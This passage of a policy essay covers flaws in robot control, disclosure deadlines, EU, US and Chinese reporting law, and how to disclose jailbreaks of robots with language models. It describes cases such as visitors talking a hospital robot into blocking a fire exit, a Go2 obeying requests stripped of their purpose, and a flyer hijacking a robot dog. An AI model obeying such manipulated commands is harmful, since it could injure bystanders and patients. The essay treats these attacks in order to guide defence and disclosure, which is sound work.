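The number of possible inputs and outputs matters as well. A model that accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5000 possible prompts, far too many to check. A robot can have far fewer possible commands. The Go2's language model could call 24 functions, so if none of them took a number such as a distance, there would be about 8 million five-step plans. A computer that checked one plan every thousandth of a second would finish in a little over two hours, but checking all ten-step plans would take about 2,000 years.

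Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting a model to a small set of approved templates that people can check in advance. In the extreme case, a lookup table replaces the model entirely. The Go2's built-in voice module works roughly like this, with one fixed action for each phrase. It is much less fun to talk to, but no wording can make it do something that isn't on the list. But even a complete check of the commands doesn't cover the robot's surroundings.

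### Whether ordinary software is any different

A robot maker could object that companies patch ordinary software every day, even though nobody can prove it free of flaws in general either. Rice's theorem, from 1953, supports the point about proof. It shows that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

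For example, a program that performs some unknown calculation and then switches off a robot's brakes is dangerous only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to filters that judge programs written by a language model. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly requires a computer with unlimited memory, which doesn't exist, but point out that virus scanners struggle with the same task in practice.

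So the comparison is fair for blanket promises of safety. Unitree can't buy a tool that certifies any firmware as safe, and patching one flaw doesn't prove there are no others.

The comparison no longer holds when the maker has to repair one particular flaw. Engineers can write a program that is easy to check and prove that it has a specific property, without needing an algorithm that judges every possible program. For UniPwn, the property would be that the robot never runs text from the Wi-Fi setup as a command. An engineer can state that rule exactly, find the line that breaks it and confirm that the corrected script follows it. When a learned model accepts a request to block an emergency exit, there is no such line to correct, and nobody can state exactly the rule it should follow.

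For learned models, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A model of fixed size with a limit on prompt length has a finite number of inputs, so a computer could in principle test them all, but there are far too many to test in practice. Researchers can check some small networks exactly without trying every input, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no such method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. Faster methods would help answer questions such as whether a small change to an image can alter a network's answer, but researchers would still need to define a harmful order.

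Restricting a delivery robot to a fixed list of destinations moves part of the problem back into ordinary software. If the list has 30 entries, an engineer can prove that the robot will never accept a 31st, whatever anyone says to it. The model may still pick the wrong one of the 30, and the maker can only reduce how often that happens.

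## Disclosure deadlines for machines that can injure people

When a robot's flaw is in ordinary code, the maker still needs time to correct it, test the robot and get the update to owners. Whoever found the flaw has to decide how long to wait before publishing it. Most disclosure policies with a fixed deadline allow between 45 and 120 days. These policies were written mostly with computers in mind, where publishing too early is more likely to expose someone's data than to injure someone.

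### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a Danish company makes a robot that carries meals and linen around hospitals. Technicians can steer it by hand over a maintenance radio, and a researcher discovers that the radio accepts commands from anyone nearby. In disclosure policies, the researcher is called the "finder" and the company the "vendor". The finder sends the vendor a private report with the firmware version, a description of the flaw and enough detail to reproduce it.

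CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) suggests replying to a vulnerability report within two or three business days. The guide, which the US agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, also advises vendors to keep these reports out of the customer support inbox, where staff may overlook or accidentally leak them. The vendor then reproduces the attack, works out which of its products have the flaw and writes a fix. The guide recommends letting the person who found the flaw check the fix. It also recommends that the vendor search its code for similar mistakes, which would have been useful after UniPwn, where two scripts contained the same mistake.

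A coordinator such as CERT/CC helps when the vendor doesn't answer or when several companies need the fix. If a robot's radio came from a supplier that also sells to makers of robot lawnmowers, the person who found the flaw probably wouldn't know whom to warn. The coordinator can pass the report to everyone who needs it and negotiate a common publication date. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* does the same for industrial control systems, medical devices and AI, and accepts anonymous reports.

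Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor authorized to issue CVE numbers gets the first chance to assign one to the flaw, and otherwise CERT/CC does it. VicOne reserves the number before the vendor starts the repair, so everyone involved can refer to the flaw by the same number from early on.

The process ends with a public advisory that lists the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and what owners should do. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* includes a stage before publication in which customers may get time to obtain, test and install the fix. This is practical for a company with 80 hospitals as customers, but if a company had to notify thousands of private owners, the news would get out almost immediately. Some vendors release a fix without mentioning the flaw. The CISA guide advises against this, because owners are much less likely to install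 an update when they don't know what it is for.

### How long finders wait

The best-known deadline is probably the 90 days set by Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Alias Robotics, which copied its policy from Google's, also gives vendors 90 days and encourages other researchers to copy its policy. VulnCheck allows 120 days but never extends the deadline.

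| Policy | Normal deadline | Later publication | Earlier publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a patch | If the repair requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system; other dates are negotiable | If attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that arrives in time | Up to 14 days if the vendor commits to a fix by then | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
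| CISA | No fixed number | If customers need time to test and install the patch | As early as 45 days after the first attempt at contact if the vendor is silent or won't set a reasonable date |
| Alias Robotics | 90 days | Some leniency just after the deadline | When the vendor releases a fix |
| VicOne | No number given | Not specified | Not specified |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | Never | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw, or when the vendor publishes a patch |

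The two policies written for robots contain little that is specific to robots. Alias argues that deadlines matter more for machines that can touch people, but it sets the same deadline Google uses for browsers. VicOne's policy mentions physical safety and follows an international standard for disclosure, but a finder can't tell from it when an advisory will appear. It also excludes end-of-life products, so someone who finds a flaw in an abandoned robot has to get a CVE number elsewhere.

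Someone who finds a flaw may not have to wait the full period if the vendor ignores the report. *Legal & Privacy*, from the security company Dragos and last updated in 2022, gives makers of industrial systems 28 days to acknowledge a flaw before Dragos moves towards publishing it.

Google Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware, although it acknowledges that quick repairs can be very difficult for hardware vendors. It has granted longer exceptions in only ten of about 2,100 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. Four others, for flaws in phone modems, lasted between 136 and 174 days. These cases resemble a flaw in a robot's middleware because many companies had to build the repair into their own products.

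### Arguments over longer embargoes

Robot makers have good reasons to ask for more than 90 days. They need to check that the patched robot still brakes properly and keeps its balance, and their customers may have to test it again on site. The 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation suit a phone that updates overnight. If hospitals stop their robots for maintenance every six months, only about one in six could install a patch at a scheduled stop within 30 days of its release, and about half within 90.

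During that time, someone who reads the technical details could use them to hurt a patient. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because its reports typically cover only one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. This argument is less convincing for robots. Project Zero also notes that attackers prefer flaws that require little extra work, such as design mistakes, and a radio that accepts commands from strangers is a design mistake. The researchers who found UniPwn also published a complete working demonstration.

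Finders reply that an embargo protects owners only while nobody else knows about the flaw. That is harder to assume now that AI tools can find robot flaws within hours. For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. After the team introduced deadlines and the 14-day extension, vendors fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws in time. The team is reporting its own results, though, and it deals with vendors such as Apple and Microsoft, which have large security departments. A small robot company might miss the deadline even if it tried hard.

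Unitree's handling of UniPwn suggests that some vendors don't try to fix a flaw until it is public. A longer embargo would have given Unitree more time, but there is little reason to think the company would have used it.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a vendor's steady, good-faith progress as a reason to wait, and silence or denial as a reason to publish early. Its advice on severity is hard to apply to robots. It lists severe effects on safety-critical systems as a reason to hold back, but under CERT/CC's disclosure policy, especially serious threats are expected to shorten the schedule, and a flaw that could make a robot run into patients fits both descriptions.

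The best way to decide when to disclose a flaw is probably to ask whether owners could protect themselves once they knew about it. If they can stop the attack by turning off a radio, they should hear about it soon. If the only fix is a patch that will be ready in three weeks, waiting is easier to justify, although owners could still stop using the robot until then.

Someone who finds a flaw can also warn owners early and publish the technical details later. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but gives no technical details. It wants to alert companies that use the product in their own products, since they often take a long time to pass on a fix. Such a notice could tell a robot maker that a fix for its middleware was coming.

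CERT/CC warns against such hints because a skilled person may need to know only which feature has a flaw to find it. Willis answers that all complex software has flaws, so a product's name tells attackers very little. Both can be right. An attacker who knows only that a hospital robot has a flaw faces months of searching, while one who knows the flaw is in its maintenance radio may find it in an afternoon. But owners need that detail to know what to switch off.

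### Advice to owners before the patch

The Danish company could advise hospitals to turn off the maintenance radio until the patch arrives, but it should first check what else uses that radio. If the wireless emergency stop relies on it, turning the radio off would protect patients from attackers but make it harder for a nurse to stop a robot that malfunctions for some other reason.

Moving the robots to a separate network would not stop this attack, which comes over the radio. It would help against an attack through the hospital's computers, but the robots might then lose contact with the server that keeps them from meeting head-on in a corridor.

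If the radio has to stay on, the hospital can lower the robots' top speed, keep them out of public corridors or have someone walk beside them. These steps don't prevent an attack, but they make an injury less likely. Parking the robots is safest. A hospital can usually manage without a linen robot for a week, but may find it much harder to manage without one that delivers medicines at night.

Useful advice also lists the affected versions, the functions owners will lose, a way to check that the change worked, and the date when they can expect to reverse it. According to the CISA guide, vendors should publish this information where anyone can read it without logging in, and should not assume that customers have followed earlier security recommendations. A hospital, for example, may have left the radio on for years because nobody knew it was there.

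### The EU's reporting deadlines

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to another device or network, including most robots. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are using. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the duty to report a flaw requires reliable evidence that someone exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who hacks his own robot therefore doesn't trigger this duty, however dangerous the flaw. An attacker getting into the server that sends out the robot's updates could count as a severe incident.

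The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any steps that users can take. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. According to Mondaq, the European Commission's guidance counts a company as aware once it is reasonably certain, following a quick initial assessment if necessary. A single confused email from a customer would probably not make the company aware in this sense, but the company would struggle to justify leaving the email unread for a week.

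All these reports go through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer picks the national response team that receives its report, normally the one in the country where it makes its security decisions. If it picks the wrong one, it may have to file again. A manufacturer without a main office in the EU, which may include Unitree, chooses based on where its authorised representative is or, if it has none, where its importer, its distributor or most of its users are.

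The response team normally forwards the report immediately to its counterparts wherever the robot is sold. It can delay this for cybersecurity reasons, such as when the finder and the vendor are coordinating a disclosure. Critics of mandatory reporting worry that a collection of reports on unpatched flaws would attract spies. The option to delay partly addresses this worry, as does the rule's restriction to flaws that at least one attacker already knows.

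A manufacturer must also inform affected users after it becomes aware of an exploited flaw, but the Act doesn't say within how many hours. If the manufacturer is too slow, the response team may tell users itself. A government office could therefore know about an attack on Friday while a hospital keeps using the robot all weekend. The Act should have set a deadline for telling the hospital too, because the hospital is the one that can turn off the radio.

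### Updates and support from December 2027

The rest of the European Union's Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, separately from new features where technically feasible. They will also need a disclosure policy and a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities. They must support each product for at least five years, unless it is expected to be in use for less time, and show buyers the date support ends at the time of purchase.

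The Act requires automatic security updates "where applicable", but users must be able to postpone them or opt out, so a factory can test a patch before its robot arms install it. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the flaw, but it may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. The Act sets no maximum for this delay, which gives robot makers some of the flexibility they want but also gives slow companies an excuse for waiting.

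Most robots already in use will get little from these rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products sold before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The exception is the reporting duty, which covers older products even when the manufacturer no longer supports them. A company may therefore have to report an attack on an old robot within a day but have no duty under the Act to repair it.

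Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. However, the article on fines does not apply until December 2027, so a manufacturer that misses a reporting deadline before then seems to risk little under the Act itself.

Lawmakers are still changing the related rules. A provision that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements with the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June 2026 the Council of the EU was still discussing a broader package that includes a national entry point for reports. The package could change where companies file, so they should check the current procedure first.

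### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the robot's safety rather than disclosure. The machine must resist malicious interference and record changes to its safety software, and the record must stay available for five years. After an accident, investigators could use it to see which version the robot was running.

If a manufacturer learns that its machine is dangerous, the regulation requires it to take corrective action and inform the authorities immediately, not within 90 days. This requirement could apply to the hospital robot before anyone attacks it, if the authorities treat an unlocked radio as a danger in itself. The regulation is too new for anyone to know how strictly they will interpret it.

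Robots with learned safety functions also fall mainly under this regulation. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* reports that the EU's 2026 reform removed machinery from the AI Act's direct rules for high-risk systems so that manufacturers would not have to certify a machine twice. A further proposal to amend the Machinery Regulation covers digital paperwork and common technical specifications. A parliamentary committee had approved it by February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026).

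### Medical robots, vehicles and Chinese makers

Medical devices and road vehicles are outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own laws. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots and medical exoskeletons. Since 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of new connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure. If a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks, they must patch it as soon as possible, outside their usual update cycle.

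The FDA's 2016 guidance gives more precise deadlines for uncontrolled risks. A company should tell customers within 30 days of learning about such a flaw and distribute a fix within 60. If the company also belongs to an organisation that shares threat information, and nobody has died or been seriously harmed, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its usual requirement to report the correction. Otherwise, the company normally has to report within ten working days of starting a correction that reduces a risk to health. The guidance isn't binding, but it is a good model for robots because customers hear about the danger before the fix is ready.

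US carmakers must notify the road safety regulator within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. They then have 60 days to notify owners. If the repair isn't ready, they send one letter about the danger and another when the repair is available. A software flaw can lead to a recall even if no criminal has used it. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. But companies have a reason to delay deciding that there is a defect, because the deadlines don't start until they do.

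A Go2 or a hospital linen robot is not a car, and it is usually not a medical device. US companies must report serious hazards in consumer products to a different regulator within 24 hours, but it is unclear when a flaw that only an attacker can exploit counts as such a hazard.

Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Unlike the European duty, this applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. A finder who privately tells a Chinese robot maker about a flaw should therefore expect the Chinese government to know within two days, usually long before owners do. Critics abroad worry that intelligence agencies could use such flaws before a patch exists. The ministry can also use the reports to warn companies and press slow vendors, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the reports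 serve each purpose.

The Chinese rules also restrict finders, who generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix unless the authorities agree. Nor may they give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. A researcher in Shanghai therefore can't report an unpublished flaw to CERT/CC when a local company ignores him.

### One flaw on two timelines

Suppose the finder reports a flaw in the hospital robot's radio on Monday, 1 February 2027. No attacker knows about it, and the Danish company releases a patch 70 days later, on 12 April. The date the details become public depends on which disclosure policy the finder chooses.

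| Policy | If the patch arrives on 12 April | If no patch arrives |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 18 March, unless it agrees to wait | 18 March, unless it agrees to wait |
| CISA | On an agreed date | From 18 March if the company is silent |
| Alias Robotics | About 12 April | 2 May |
| Google Project Zero | 12 May | 2 May |
| VulnCheck | 12 April | 1 June |

CERT/CC's normal deadline would leave hospitals without a patch for 25 days after publication. CERT/CC would probably agree to wait for a company that was making progress, especially with a robot that moves among patients. A better plan would be to tell the hospitals privately in February to turn off the radio, then publish a short advisory with the patch in April and withhold the technical details until the hospitals have had time to install the patch.

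The company doesn't have to report anything under the Cyber Resilience Act, because nobody has exploited the flaw. A Chinese company would have to inform its ministry by 3 February. If the robot were a medical device in the United States and the FDA considered the risk uncontrolled, the company should tell customers by 3 March and distribute a fix by 2 April, so the April patch would be ten days late.

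Now suppose that somebody uses the flaw before the patch is ready.

| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 4 March, 09:00 | A hospital tells the company that a robot left its route and hit a visitor |
| Thursday, 4 March, 15:00 | The company finds a stranger's commands in the robot's log, and the EU clock starts |
| Friday, 5 March, 15:00 | The early warning is due |
| Saturday, 6 March | The company sends out a settings update that turns off the radio |
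| Sunday, 7 March, 15:00 | The full notification is due |
| Friday, 12 March | The finder can publish under a seven-day rule, counted from hearing about the attack on 5 March |
| Saturday, 20 March | The final report is due, 14 days after the settings update |
| Monday, 22 March | The company releases the patch, three weeks earlier than planned |

The company should phone every hospital on Thursday afternoon, although the Act sets no exact deadline for that. Because the robot has hurt someone, the company also has to inform the safety authorities immediately under the Machinery Regulation. The early warning needs little information, so a small company can submit it in a day if someone already has an account on the reporting website. The 72 hours include the weekend, so somebody has to work on Sunday.

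The final report's due date is less clear. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says 14 days after a "corrective measure", which would mean 5 April if only the patch counts. But the Act also mentions mitigating measures, and turning off the radio is one, so the company should plan for 20 March.

Publishing the details on 12 March would give other attackers ten days to use them before the patch. The finder could reasonably argue that at least one attacker already knows about the flaw and that turning off the radio stops the attack. But some hospitals may not have received the settings update, or may have turned the radio back on because a technician needed it. The finder should ask the company how many robots still have the radio on, and hold back the technical details if more than a few do.

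## Disclosing a jailbreak that has no complete fix

The researcher who found the flaw in the hospital robot's radio could agree to stay silent until the patch was out. Suppose another researcher discovers that visitors can talk the same robot into blocking a fire exit. The company could retrain the model or add a classifier, but either would probably only make the attack fail more often. If the second researcher has promised to wait for a complete fix, the hospitals may never hear about the problem.

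### Why the embargo has no natural end

For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep the details private until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". The same rule could suit jailbreaks, but somebody has to decide what mitigation is sufficient. A company might be satisfied once an attack usually fails, while a hospital with a robot near its fire exits could reasonably disagree.

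Some jailbreaks are hardly secret. The Penn researchers usually got the Go2 to obey just by leaving out the purpose of a request. An owner could discover this by accident, so an embargo would mostly hide it from people who might take precautions.

The same attack may also work on several companies' models. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that systems with similar training data or a similar design often share flaws. Keeping the attack secret then depends on everyone who receives the report. If 12 companies each have a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them do is about 54%, and telling the robot makers who buy their models would lower it further.

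Telling many companies about a flaw doesn't guarantee many repairs either. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recall how Boucher and colleagues found that one invisible change to a text could mislead commercial language software from several companies. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies made no fix at the time.

A robot's maker may not control the model it runs on, which is why the Penn team wrote to AI companies as well as robot makers. A fixed publication date seems better than waiting until both are ready, which would let the slower one set the date. Forty-five or 90 days is enough for the quicker repairs, such as removing a command or adding a simple filter. On that date, the finder could publish the kind of attack and its effect, but share the exact wording only privately, with researchers who want to test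 the repair.

### CERT/CC's warning about a whole method

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note about a flaw that nobody could patch. VU#425163 concerns classifiers that learn by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights θ in many small steps to reduce its average error, and ends with weights θ̂ that are good enough rather than perfect. If the network f gives an input x the label y, an attacker can, according to the note, find another input x′ with

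|x′ − x| < ε and f(θ̂, x′) = y′

where ε is an arbitrary small distance and y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues provably resist very small changes. But the practical warning still holds.

CERT/CC calls this "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and gives examples from several products. Stickers on a closed test road made a Tesla change lanes, and special glasses fooled face recognition. The attacks took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but it recommended protecting the system around the model and training the model on such attacks, which makes it harder to fool but guarantees nothing. It also warned that cleaning up the input or hiding the network's gradients doesn't work against an attacker who expects it.

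CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note describes a method rather than a product. This was sensible, since researchers had been publishing such attacks for years and an embargo would have protected nobody. The note is a useful precedent for publishing a warning without a fix, because it comes from a respected coordinator. It is much less useful to robot owners. It doesn't list affected products, and CERT/CC complains that vendors rarely reveal which algorithms they use. The severity score is 0 because the fields behind it are blank, so a security team that sorts warnings by severity would see this one last.

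*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from CERT/CC's parent institution, Carnegie Mellon University, considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. In its disclosure guide, CERT/CC now says that many of the difficulties it first listed for internet-connected devices also apply to AI. By 2026 it had a more concrete plan, described in Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC and a specialist AI team will review reports of AI flaws, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange disclosure with all of them. The article gives no example of a jailbreak that went through this process.

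### One report for every affected company

Stanford HAI summarises three proposals from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Appel and colleagues. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws and rules for testers, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy. The second is legal protection for good-faith testers, so that companies don't sue them or ban their accounts. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers have done about them.

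Legal protection for testers is more complicated with robots because a robot can depend on more than one company's services. Someone who jailbreaks a Go2 uses Unitree's account system and, through it, OpenAI's model. A promise from OpenAI not to ban testers would help little if Unitree then locked the robot, so both companies would have to make it.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting systems, then turned the standard form into a website called *FLARE-AI*. The existing systems had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight could share reports with other organisations. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. Users can download their report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

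Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to reproduce a flaw they need the model's version as well as its name, and how the tester reached it, for instance through a website or another company's product. A useful robot report would also need to describe the firmware, the standing instructions if the tester knows them, and the robot's surroundings.

The website is still a demonstration. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say it delivers reports to only a few organisations so far. They estimate that informing a dozen companies through separate forms could take a researcher a day or more, which is a good reason to build the site. But nobody has measured whether it leads to faster repairs, and sending a report to more companies gives it more chances to leak. The site removes one of those chances by not storing reports by default.

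### What the AI companies' rules allow

Someone with a robot jailbreak to report will find that most programmes exclude it. The table covers rules from 2025 and 2026.

| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | May the finder publish? | Publication deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | No; they go to a separate channel | After a fix or "sufficient mitigation", at an agreed time | None |
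| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | No, except in occasional private campaigns | Not specified in the announcement | None given |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Yes, universal ones | A confidentiality agreement applies | None given |
| Anthropic, security flaws | No, but it welcomes them by email | After written notice from Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Yes, universal ones about biological threats | Only with consent, even after a repair | None |
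| Google, AI reward programme | Probably not, if they only produce forbidden content | The programme has a route to publication | None mentioned by Longpre and colleagues |

The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, comes closest to covering robots. It pays for reports of third-party text hijacking an AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. The flyer that made VicOne's robot dog punch seems similar, but the programme covers OpenAI's own products. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to harm if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A jailbroken robot can harm someone, but the jailbreak is hard to repair because it has no such step. A report about the Go2's switch for obstacle avoidance would have a better chance, although Unitree would have to remove the switch.

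The largest jailbreak rewards are for biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its payment for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, while Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000. Both require a confidentiality agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy is easier to justify for biology than for robots, because the answers could help someone make a weapon. But a universal jailbreak might also work on a robot that uses the same model. A tester who has signed can't warn the robot's maker without permission, so the AI company should pass on the warning itself.

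For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. They must wait for written notice, and Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Someone who emails a jailbreak therefore has no clear rule on publishing and no clear legal protection. They may also be unsure which address to use, because the bounty rules Anthropic posted in May 2026 give a different one from the policy.

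Longpre and colleagues report that Google's programme recognises four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them. Reports about forbidden content go elsewhere. Google's form, like CERT/CC's, has a field for whether the flaw is already public. The answer helps staff decide what to handle first. When Google's Project Zero finds a flaw in another company's product, it gives that company 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. A similar limit for jailbreaks of Google's models would be only fair.

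These companies are not unusual. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaks were in scope in 27% of cases and prompt injection in 71%. The 27% must refer to a small subset of the vendors, because 27% of 264 is about 71, more than the 48 that mention AI flaws.

### Whether a jailbreak should get a CVE number

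CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A hospital's rule that its robot must not block fire exits could count as such a policy, although some would call it a safety rule. Piao and colleagues describe the view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is treated the same whether it exploited a database or a language model. By that reasoning, a stranger who steers a robot into someone has exploited a vulnerability, whether he used a radio signal or a prompt.

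A number would also let two robot makers that use the same model tell whether they had received the same report. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argues that applying ordinary disclosure practices to AI would make organisations more aware of its weaknesses, which many of them know little about.

OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks and generally doesn't number flaws on its servers, so a jailbreak of the Go2's cloud model would not qualify on either ground. Caution is reasonable, because if every wording got its own number, one program could quickly generate more entries than the database could handle. A single number per model for "can be jailbroken" would apply to every model and never be closed. Longpre and colleagues point out that a learned model has no clear line between an exploited and a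 normal state. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that such flaws need their own disclosure process.

Disclosing a jailbreak that has no complete fix has little precedent. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning. That count must exclude ordinary bugs in AI software, which are far more common.

It may be best to assign a CVE number to the behaviour of a particular robot rather than to the wording of an attack. For example, a record could state that strangers can talk the hospital robot into blocking exits when it runs certain firmware and a certain model. New wordings of the attack would go under the same number. Any part of the problem that is a code flaw, such as a missing check on who is speaking, could have its own record and a real patch. CERT/CC would be a natural issuer, since Carnegie Mellon University quotes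 one of its technical directors as saying the team can issue CVE numbers for AI flaws.

### Whether it counts under EU law

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" is broad, and the definition requires neither a coding mistake nor an available patch. EU law also defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to a system's users and other people. On this reading, a robot that a passer-by can talk into blocking an exit has a vulnerability.

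A manufacturer could reply that nobody broke into the robot, because it carried out an order received through its normal microphone and its data and software remained intact. The stronger objection is that another part of the Act requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since no developer can rule out every jailbreak, counting them all as vulnerabilities might make it illegal to sell any robot with a language model, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted.

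However, the Act ties this requirement to a risk assessment and defines a flaw as "exploitable" if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. A jailbreak that makes a toy robot rude would hardly matter under this test, but one that lets a stranger disable obstacle avoidance should. The Act's reporting rules also mention mitigating measures, so lawmakers didn't expect a complete fix every time. The broad reading therefore seems more convincing for attacks by strangers. An owner who jailbreaks his own robot still wouldn't trigger the duty to report exploited flaws.

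It is less clear who would have to act when the model runs in the cloud. The Act treats remote software as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed under its responsibility. The Go2's AI mode needs a language model, but it uses OpenAI's, which Unitree didn't develop. Unitree did choose to let that model control the robot, so the company would have difficulty arguing that the whole problem lies outside its product.

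### A notice for owners when only mitigation exists

No standard seems to prescribe what a robot maker should publish when it can only partly fix a jailbreak. The outline below therefore combines ideas from CERT/CC's note and the FLARE-AI form with the measurements that matter most in jailbreak tests. The example is an invented notice for the hospital robot.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
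| Affected versions | Firmware 4.0 to 4.3 with the language model of 3 May 2027; tested in English and Danish |
| Possible effect | A visitor can talk the robot into stopping in front of a fire exit |
| What the company changed | Added a classifier on 10 June; the cause remains |
| Remaining success rate | 6 of 200 single requests, down from 170 of 200; testers with an hour each succeeded in 4 of 10 sessions |
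| Test conditions | Real robot in two corridors; outside testers who knew about the classifier |
| Limits on use | Turn off spoken requests on floors with only one exit |
| Next test | 10 September, or before any change of model |

The notice needs to include both success rates. Six of 200 is 3%, or perhaps as much as 6% allowing for chance, and a hospital might accept that if visitors tried only once. Four successful sessions out of ten better indicate what someone with time to keep trying could do in a waiting room. Either rate would be almost useless without the test conditions, because a weak classifier can look excellent when tested on a fixed list of old prompts.

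An attacker who reads the notice can learn from the 3% success rate that he should keep trying, but he could learn the same thing by talking to the robot for a few minutes. The notice should leave out the wording that worked and describe only the kind of request, in enough detail for staff to recognise it. It should also avoid the word "fixed", because a nurse who reads that may turn spoken requests back on.

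Companies have a reason not to publish such figures, because a maker that admits to 3% looks worse than a competitor that has never tested its robot. Hospitals could reduce this problem by asking every supplier for the same figures before buying, and a coordinator could publish several makers' results on the same day.

The date of the next test matters because the rate can change even if the robot maker does nothing. The model provider may release a new version, or someone may post a better attack online. If there is no new result by the end of 10 September, the hospital should treat the old rate as out of date and turn off spoken requests near the exits on every floor until the company tests again.
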